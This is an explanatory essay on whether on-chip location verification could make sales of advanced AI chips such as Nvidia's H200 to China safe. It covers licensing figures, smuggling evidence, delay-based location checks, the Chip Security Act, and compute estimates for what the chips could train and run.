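# Does on-chip verification make it safe to sell advanced AI chips to a rival state?

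## What is being sold, to whom, and what would "safe" mean?

On-chip verification refers to functions in an AI chip or its firmware that let an outsider check which chip it is, where it is, and perhaps what it is doing. The idea has supporters in Washington because the United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and smugglers keep evading the restrictions. Supporters argue that the United States could safely license more sales if it could check where every chip was. Whether that follows depends on what the United States fears. One fear is that chips will be diverted. But a Chinese company that buys chips lawfully and keeps them where the licence requires can still use them, and many critics of the trade object to that use.

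### What the chips do

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known come from Nvidia, an American company, and its American competitor AMD makes similar ones. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that accelerators, unlike ordinary processors, perform huge numbers of calculations at the same time. This suits AI because a model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training or running it consists mainly of multiplying and adding those numbers, mostly in steps that don't depend on one another.

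Training makes or improves a model. The developer's software runs the model on an example, measures how far the output was from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over trillions of fragments of text. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers, without changing its weights. The developer pays the large cost of training once for each model, while the cost of inference grows with every user. The two now overlap, because developers also train models by having them attempt problems and learn from the graded attempts, which involves a good deal of inference. An accelerator such as Nvidia's H200 can do both, and its owner can switch it from one to the other.

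The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a training run,

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time.

The number of chips a company has limits the size of its training runs. An H200 has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a company runs 10,000 of them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and gets 40% of the rated speed in practice, it does about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. With 100,000 chips, it could do ten times as much in the same 100 days, or the same amount in ten, if its network could keep that many chips busy. A company with few chips can run them for only so much longer, because a model that takes two years to train is out of date by the time it is finished. The number of chips doesn't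 strictly limit the quality of the model, since better training methods get more out of each FLOP.

For inference, the number of chips limits how fast a country can generate output. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If one chip generates 1,000 tokens a second across all its users, and an AI agent (a model that works through a long task on its own) uses 50 a second, then one chip supports 20 agents and 10,000 chips support 200,000. These rates are illustrative, and real ones vary a great deal with the size of the model and the memory of the chip, but for a given model, halving the number of chips halves the number of agents. A country short of chips might have a model as good as its rival's but be unable to run it for many people, or on many tasks, at once.

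Chips are also the part of AI that a government can most easily withhold. Anyone who has a program can copy it for free, but only a few companies can make accelerators. The chips also need specialised high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply, as ABC News notes.

### Licences, diversion and capability transfer

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer, usually under conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on licence applications and polices breaches. BIS may review applications under a presumption of denial, which the applicant must overcome, or case by case, on their merits. Applications are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the department to give them to the chairman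 or senior minority member of the relevant congressional committees on request. The office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited this requirement when he asked for some applications. The same Act allowed that committee to publish the licensing figures for China in November 2026.

Two things can go wrong after a sale. The first is diversion, where a chip reaches a place or user its licence does not allow. For example, a dealer in Southeast Asia might buy servers for a local data centre and then secretly ship them to Shenzhen. Nobody in the debate doubts that this happens. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that the company had complied with export controls.

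Capability transfer is the AI capability a buyer gains by lawfully using the chips it was sold. Suppose a Chinese internet company buys 10,000 H200s with BIS approval, installs them in the building named on its application and trains a better language model than it could have trained before. The company has broken no rule, and an inspector would find every chip where it should be.

Remote access falls between the two. A Chinese developer can rent time on accelerators in another country and use their computing power without the chips ever reaching China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the complaint of the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Commerce Department moved against the practice with a rule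 on 16 November 2026. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) welcomed the rule as overdue protection for the American lead. Until then, such renting had been a loophole that allowed capability to be transferred without a sale. Now a data centre that rents to a restricted company is giving a barred user access to a chip that has not moved, so a check on the chip's location would not reveal it.

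### The H200 sales

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia has since released two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and is not allowed to sell either to China. The H200 is still a strong chip. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, says it has capabilities that Chinese alternatives have yet to match and is useful for training, particularly with Nvidia's own software.

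In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia and AMD redesigned some products to comply. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which had been off limits, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, so the US government takes its share as a tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In January 2026 BIS formalised the policy by replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications for the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and similar chips, subject to security and supply conditions.

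Companies requested approval for 3.4 million chips and received it for "more than 879,000", or about one in four, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), dated 19 November. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number in the committee's records as 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026.

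The buyers included some of China's largest technology companies. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story, lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, 75,000 for the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, although some approved buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. Their combined 272,000 chips make up 31% of the approvals. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the AI chips sent to China had gone to such companies. That percentage is correct for approved chips, but nobody has published a breakdown of the chips sent.

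The difference is large because almost no chips shipped for months. On 11 May, according to Inquisitr, the official status of the shipments was still "approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". By then the obstacle was the Chinese government, which was reluctant to depend on American technology and insisted on approving each purchase itself. The technology publication *The Information* reported that month that Chinese officials might let in fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training, and wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference.

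The first sizeable deliveries came in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, published on 19 August 2026 and based on reporting by the *Financial Times*, put them at roughly 10,000 chips each for Tencent and for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to the newspaper, the US had allowed each company up to 100,000 chips (the committee's later figure for Tencent and its subsidiaries is higher), and Beijing wanted most of those kept off the mainland. By 6 November, Reuters' sources were reporting that several major internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, that some small quantities had come through intermediaries and indirect routes, and that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If "several" means four or five, the direct deliveries total 40,000 or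 50,000 chips, around a twentieth of what BIS had approved. This is a rough inference from anonymous sources, but the official releases contain no better count.

Nvidia's accounts are consistent with a small number of chips. In the quarter to 25 October, the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2% of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion. Those sales can have included only a small part of the Hong Kong stock, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be $4,000 a chip. Sellers on mainland China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, which is over $100,000 a chip. A year earlier the price had been about a third of that, still far above $4,000.

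On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Pressure from Congress has continued. Senators from both parties attacked the company's record on China at the 3 December hearing, and the Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

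H200s were only part of the trade. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. Their combined list price was above $35 billion, more than fourteen times the quarter's H200 revenue. Chip counts alone can mislead, because the same number of stronger chips would provide much more computing power.

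### Four tests of safety

People who call these sales safe or unsafe are often talking about different dangers. It helps to split the word into four tests:

1. The chips stay with the licensed buyer.
2. The buyer does not put them to barred uses, such as military ones.
3. The buyer's frontier AI, meaning its most capable models, does not advance by more than the seller can accept.
4. The seller would notice a breach in time to respond.

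A sale is safe only if it passes all four. A sale can pass the first and still fail the third, as the example of the law-abiding internet company showed.

Diversion is a failure of test 1, and paperwork can do little to prevent it, judging by the licensing records. According to the House committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". Yet Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, described as fake companies and suspected fronts for smuggling. *The New York Times* found that they had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. Neither firm answered CNBC's requests for comment, and Mast left open whether BIS had approved sales to them. Even so, the applicant's own risk assessment was plainly of little use here, and a check on the chips themselves would have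 been more useful.

Mast tends to conflate tests 1 and 2. In a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement supporting the Chip Security Act, a bill to strengthen protections on exported AI chips, he said the United States needed confidence that the chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". That wording suggests chips changing hands, but a cloud company can keep every chip in its own data center and still run jobs for an army on some of them. To apply test 2, the seller therefore needs to know what work the chips are doing. The Pentagon's list doesn't provide this, because a company's place on it reflects an allegation about the company and is no evidence of what any particular chip has computed.

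Test 3 is the most contested, and it is the one a sale could fail through capability transfer. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that Mast said at a January hearing that if Nvidia sold its chips freely to the CCP, the party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". That could happen without smuggling or military use of the chips. Others at the hearing disputed that China was about to take the lead in AI, but they too warned that wider access to American chips could greatly strengthen its AI and its armed forces.

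The answer depends on the uplift, which is the buyer's capability with the sale minus what it would have had without it, and on how much uplift the seller will tolerate. The seller's tolerance is a political choice that no measurement can supply. Senator Scott would put it at or near zero. Hendrix transcribes him as saying that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". A policy of licensing hundreds of thousands of H200s means tolerating some uplift. For test 3, the shipments should be compared with the computing the Chinese buyers would otherwise have had. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, has called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" beside the size of the market, and they nearly are relative to Nvidia's revenue, but they could still add a good deal to the buyers' computing.

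Test 4 is about whether the seller can detect a violation and respond in time. In the worked example above, 10,000 chips took 100 days to complete a training run, so an inspector who came once a year could easily arrive after the model was finished. The buyer could then keep copies of the weights even if the seller took back the chips. Diversion leaves the seller a little more room to respond, since it can at least refuse the next order, but it may learn of the diversion late. The applications that named Maginfra and New Matrix were filed between December and May, and the reports of empty offices appeared in November. The seller also needs a response that works on chips the buyer already has. Nvidia's halt cut off new deliveries immediately, but the H200s already in Chinese data centres could keep running.

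## What can on-chip verification establish today?

On-chip verification today mainly means location verification, which works out roughly where a chip is from how quickly it answers a message. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper by Brass and Aarne from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares this technique with two more familiar ones. A chip could report its position using GPS, which is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. A chip could also report the mobile masts and wifi routers around it, but this would probably take an extra antenna, and a determined owner could falsify the report too. Timing is much less precise, placing a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 km, but it relies on the speed of light, which no owner can change.

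### From a delay to a distance

The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge: a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. This is a simple case of attestation.
3. The landmark checks the signature against the matching public key. A valid signature shows that this particular chip replied, and that it did so after the challenge arrived, since nobody could have recorded the right answer in advance.
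4. The landmark converts the time between challenge and reply into a maximum distance.

The conversion is

d ≤ v(t − p)/2,

where d is the distance from the landmark to the chip, t is the round-trip time, p is the time the chip spends processing the challenge, and v is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 km/s in optical fibre. The division by two is there because the signal travels out and back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds and the processing time is negligible, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km away. If the chip needs 2 milliseconds to sign, the limit falls to 800 km. The verifier should subtract only the time that signing cannot do without. If an owner found a way to sign in 1 millisecond while the verifier went on subtracting 2, the chip could be 100 km outside the supposed limit.

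The formula gives only the maximum distance. Cables bend and routers hold messages in queues, so a chip in the next street might also take 10 milliseconds to reply. Only a quick reply therefore proves much, because the chip must be near to send it. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the policy researcher Erich Grunewald gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia, where the delay lets officials "rule out that the chip is further away". If the landmark is in Singapore, a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 km, a range that includes Kuala Lumpur. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip through fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds, and any faster reply rules Shenzhen out. With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

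According to IAPS, the method can more easily show that a chip is not in a restricted country than find a chip that could be anywhere. IAPS considers the first use probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but the second still has unresolved problems.

An owner who wants to cheat can easily delay the replies but gains little by it. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that the range of possible locations would then become suspiciously wide, perhaps covering the whole globe. Making a chip look nearer than it is takes more effort. Internet traffic usually travels well below the physical maximum speed, so an operator might assume typical speeds and draw smaller circles. A cheating owner could then use dark fibre, private optical cable without the usual congestion and detours, to return replies faster than the operator expects. Keeping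 to the formula prevents this but makes the circles larger. Radio links are faster still, at nearly 300,000 km/s, and allowing for them would turn the 1,000 km in the example into 1,500 km.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an adversary could also take over a landmark and falsify the timings directly. They suggest dense networks of landmarks near places with a high risk of diversion, and a central registry that ties each chip to a location. IAPS expects a registry to make large-scale deception impractical for most adversaries other than states. It would probably work better against smugglers than against China, whose government could help a company deceive the landmarks. These measures also work only if the secret key stays secret, which depends on hardware in the owner's possession.

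The method is cheap by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They also report that a rudimentary version has already worked on Nvidia's H100, a chip of the same generation as the H200.

### What a ping misses

A chip in a crate has no power or network connection, so it cannot respond to the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method works only once someone has installed and connected the chip, so the landmarks would not detect a diversion between export and deployment. None of the roughly 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong would respond, and the landmarks would also receive no response if the owners had moved the chips to a closed facility and started training a model.

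A disconnected chip hasn't necessarily been smuggled, because some legitimate data centres keep their machines off the public internet for security. A smuggler can do the same, since training a model doesn't require a connection to a foreign landmark. The regulator therefore needs to know which chips should respond to pings, and someone has to check in person when they don't. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), favours combining a central ping system with physical inspections to follow up leads. It concludes that the combination would help enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that its significant shortcomings have had too little attention.

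Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved filling a facility with non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. A ping would have helped, because a dummy server can't sign a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with a signature from a powered-on chip.

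### The evidence of smuggling

Location checks are justified only if chip diversion is common enough, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has changed his account of it. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares two of his statements. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he conceded that chips were being smuggled, which Mollman (2026) also reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. His admission is more credible because it went against his company's interest.

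CSET calls the diversion of chips "indisputable" but its volume unknown. In an estimate that AI Frontiers reported before publication, the Center for a New American Security put the number smuggled into China in 2024 at 100,000, with a range from tens of thousands to a million depending on the assumptions. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites a later estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, equivalent to one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. If that is about right, smugglers brought in roughly half as many chips in two years as BIS approved for China in six months, and far more than Chinese companies are known to have received under those approvals. Grunewald told *The Economist* in 2025 that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training models.

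Trade records give more detail about the routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, combines Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings, and identifies three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips "likely" reach Chinese users. It covers purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under American scrutiny. Such records can show that a shipment went to a suspicious firm, but they seldom show where the chips are now, which a ping would help to establish.

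Under the current rules, Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips unless they had "knowledge" of the intended diversion. They are not allowed to deliberately avoid finding out, but it is hard to prove from paperwork that they suspected anything. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. He also said he had not believed that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer now under investigation, was diverting chips. Better information would also make it harder for a seller to claim it didn't know, for example if it had received a signed reply from the wrong country, or no reply for months.

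### Location, user and use

Avellar and Grunewald sort the available checks by which of three separate facts they address: where a chip is, who controls it and what it is doing. They consider only methods that governments and companies could put in place within about a year.

| What it checks | Method | Main evidence | Maturity | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Export document checks | Invoices, shipping and warehouse records | Relatively established | Low |
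| Location | On-site inspections | Chips seen in place | Established | High |
| Location | Remote video inspections | Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium |
| Location | Auditor-directed video walkthroughs | Staff filming on instruction | Relatively established | Medium |
| Location | Random return requests | Selected chips sent in for examination | Novel | High |
| Location | Delay-based verification | Signed replies and their timing | Novel | High |
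| User | Enhanced customer checks | Ownership records and sanctions lists | Established | Medium |
| User | Audits of customer checks | The exporter's files | Relatively established | Medium |
| Use | Comparison of declared use with line of business | Declarations and company records | Relatively established | Low |
| Use | Audits of computing supplied by cloud firms | Allocation logs, bills and usage figures | Novel | Medium |

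A "high" rating means that brokers, companies hiding behind intermediaries, and well-resourced groups linked to a state would find a method hard to evade. The two researchers based the ratings on their judgement and did not test them empirically. Their "high" rating for delay-based verification seems generous given the weaknesses they list, at least where a state is helping the chip's owner. The rating is more plausible for a broker's customer who wants to run smuggled chips in an ordinary, connected data centre.

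BIS could check on chips without any new function in them by requesting random returns. It would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips, so a modest number of requests wouldn't disrupt them much. The method also works for chips that are switched off. The embassies and consulates would need trained staff and secure storage, and BIS would first have to create a registry of owners.

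The two checks on use are much weaker than the best checks on location. The first compares a customer's declared purpose with its business, so heavy computing by a small biology laboratory would prompt questions. Avellar and Grunewald concede that a sophisticated buyer could set up a front company with a suitable business. In the second, an auditor examines a cloud provider's records to see how much computing each customer received. Neither check obtains evidence from the chip about the job it is running. The amount of computing a customer buys is a poor guide to its purpose, and Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount. A military user with an innocuous business description and moderate computing use could pass both checks.

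### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the main attempt to make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and two Republican and two Democratic representatives introduced a House version on 15 May. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. It must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable with the techniques feasible at the time. The mechanism need not be in the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and includes periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department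 would choose among these options, so a law widely described as chip tracking could in practice rely on visits and inventories. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits need not be unannounced, which would give an owner time to move equipment. The objection seems sound, especially after the Super Micro case.

Supporters present the flexibility as a strength. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that audits would let companies keep data centres disconnected from the internet, and that companies, not the government, would provide the proof. It also quotes a clause saying the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside an approved area). The clause partly addresses the fear of back doors, but it also means that a chip found in the wrong country would keep working while officials investigated.

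The bill is most likely to become law as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three export-control measures to it. Senator Scott gave the last approval the three needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House could vote that week, but neither chamber had yet passed the final text.

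The package in Congress combines better tracking with tighter export controls, rather than offering China better chips in return for tracking. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, told Reuters that the legislation would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

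### Can the industry do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* had argued in 2025 that tracking did not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips.

Nvidia apparently took a different position in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, gave to *MIT Technology Review*. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster has an interest in the act as a co-sponsor,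 so his account alone would be weak evidence.

Nvidia's own products support his view, however. In 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and would help customers answer BIS audits. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that the tool is free and that the new compliance measures matter particularly to Nvidia's partners in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

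Tracking is hard to call infeasible when the largest manufacturer already offers it at that scale. The "untested" objection still has some force, because a tool that works for cooperative customers may not work against an owner trying to defeat it. Proposals also differ on who should run the checks. Avellar and Grunewald would have chipmakers operate the landmarks, and the system Nvidia has been developing uses the company's own servers. CSET recommends a third party certified by BIS, to avoid a conflict of interest. CSET's arrangement seems better, since a company that profits from selling chips has a reason not to look too hard for missing ones.

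The neocloud requirement also leaves out much of the trade with China. Tencent and Alibaba would not normally count as neoclouds because they have large, established clouds and other businesses. Huang told the Senate committee that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

### Sales to third countries and sales to the rival

Location checks are most useful for sales to countries such as Malaysia, where the United States is willing to let the chips go but worries that they will be moved on to China. A prompt reply to a landmark in Singapore is good evidence that a working chip has not moved to China, which is the kind of diversion the United States fears most in these sales. It doesn't fully establish test 1, that the chips stay with the licensed buyer, because the buyer could hand them to a neighbour without changing the timing much. AI Frontiers suggests that such checks could make it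 easier to sell to "swing states" that have good relations with both powers, and IAPS suggests that they could reduce the need for broad bans on whole countries.

Regular pings would be much better than yearly visits at meeting test 4, that the seller notices a breach in time to respond. Officials could learn within days that a chip had stopped answering or was answering from a different place. They would still need people to follow up. Avellar and Grunewald judge that even the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the agency's resource gap.

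Tests 2 (barred uses) and 3 (growth of the rival's frontier AI) remain unresolved even for chips in a third country. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department restricted remote access in November through an interim final rule. Evidence of a breach would be in customer records and cloud logs. Location checks help with test 3 indirectly, by making smuggling harder and so reducing the computing power China obtains that way.

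Most of that value disappears when the buyer is in China. On test 1, a ping can show that an H200 is still somewhere near Shenzhen, but even at its best precision of about 10 km, it could not distinguish Tencent's data centre from another company's a few streets away. That precision also requires nearby landmarks, which would have to be inside China, on networks under the Chinese government's authority. Inspections and return requests could do better, but only with that government's consent. On test 4, a seller might find out fairly soon that a chip had moved from one Chinese city to another, but not that it had changed hands within the same city.

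Delay-based checks do not help with test 2. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, who spoke in favour of them, told AI Frontiers that they would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip". Burga meant this to reassure customers about privacy, but it also means that a seller worried about military work could not use the checks to distinguish a chip running an army's targeting model from one recommending videos.

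The same limit applies to test 3. A location check cannot distinguish training from inference or show how capable the resulting model is. The Chip Security Act would not change this, because the mechanism it requires only has to detect illegal diversion.

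## What does a rival gain from chips that stay where they were sold?

The main objection to the sales is that a lawful owner can use its chips to catch up in AI, however well the seller tracks them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computing power is a main input to frontier AI. A developer with more of it can make better models and put them to work on more tasks.
2. A chip with a location check computes as well as a chip without one.
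3. The buyer may lawfully use its chips to train and run its best models.
4. So even perfect verification of location leaves capability transfer untouched.

A simple calculation supports Premise 2. If signing a reply takes 2 milliseconds and a landmark sends a challenge every hour, the chip spends about four seconds on signing over 90 days. The premise would fail if the mechanism also slowed the chip down or blocked certain jobs, but the Chip Security Act requires neither.

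Location checks can still reduce the computing power that China gets from smuggled chips. But if the United States licensed more chips because it could track them, the additional sales could easily give China more computing power than the checks take away. Companies applied to ship about seven times as many chips as smugglers are estimated to have brought in during 2024 and 2025.

### What 100,000 H200s could train

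The *Financial Times* reported that Tencent and ByteDance could each buy up to 100,000 H200s, so that is a realistic number for one company. An H200's rated speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the company gets 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, it does

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

This assumes that the company has enough electricity, that its network is fast enough for all the chips to work on one job, and that it uses them for nothing else during the 90 days. The 40% also has to account for time lost to breakdowns and restarts. Some developers could do better. DeepSeek, for example, trains in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H200 performs about twice as fast.

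Developers seldom publish how much computing they used, so outsiders estimate it, usually with the formula

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are roughly the same as weights, and a model's active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, so most of their parameters are inactive for any given token. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

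The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the Beijing company Moonshot AI trained a model with 32 billion active parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek V4* reports 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion tokens for its larger model, V4 Pro. Moonshot has not disclosed the number of tokens for its newer Kimi K3. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, assumes 35 trillion, the figure for Meituan's LongCat 2.0, and estimates that training K3 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula alone gives 2.2 × 10^25. The other two estimates in the table come from the research institute Epoch AI, which lists ByteDance's Doubao-pro at about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP among the models trained with more than 10^25. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of anywhere is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

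| Model | Developer | Estimated training FLOP | Time on 100,000 H200s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 3.0 × 10^24 | 21 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | at least 9.4 × 10^24 | at least 2.8 days |
| LongCat 2.0 | Meituan | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.4 × 10^25 | 7 days |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7 days |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | 146 days |

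A Chinese company with 100,000 H200s could therefore repeat the largest known Chinese run in about a week, or do one twelve times as large in 90 days. Tencent and ByteDance each reportedly received about 10,000 chips in August. With that many, either company could do a 90-day run slightly larger than any Chinese run in the table.

The 90-day run would be about 60% of the size of Grok 4's, but Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and newer American models may have used much more computing. The leading American developers now say little about their training, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run in November 2026 would be about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, and the Chinese run would be only 7% of that. *Trends in AI* also estimates that the largest known AI data centre,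 Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed, so 100,000 H200s would have a fifteenth of the computing power of Colossus 2. They would still have more than the Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents.

A company would also be unlikely to spend all its computing on one training run. Developers test designs and data on smaller models first, and Cunningham estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of the total. For 100,000 H200s working for a year, a fifth is about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times the computing used to train Doubao-pro. The company would have the other four-fifths for experiments.

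### What the same chips could run

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so a model with 40 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10^10 FLOP per token. Chips usually reach only a small part of their rated speed when generating text, since they spend much of the time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. At 10% utilisation, the 100,000 chips produce

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.10 / (8 × 10^10) ≈ 120 million tokens a second.

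If each AI agent uses 50 tokens a second, that is enough for about 2.5 million agents at once.

The calculation assumes that every chip is doing inference and that the agents write without pausing. Real agents often wait for a program to run or a web page to load, so more of them could share the chips. But the calculation leaves out the computing needed to process prompts and refer back to long documents, which can be considerable. The 10% is the roughest estimate, and halving it would halve the result.

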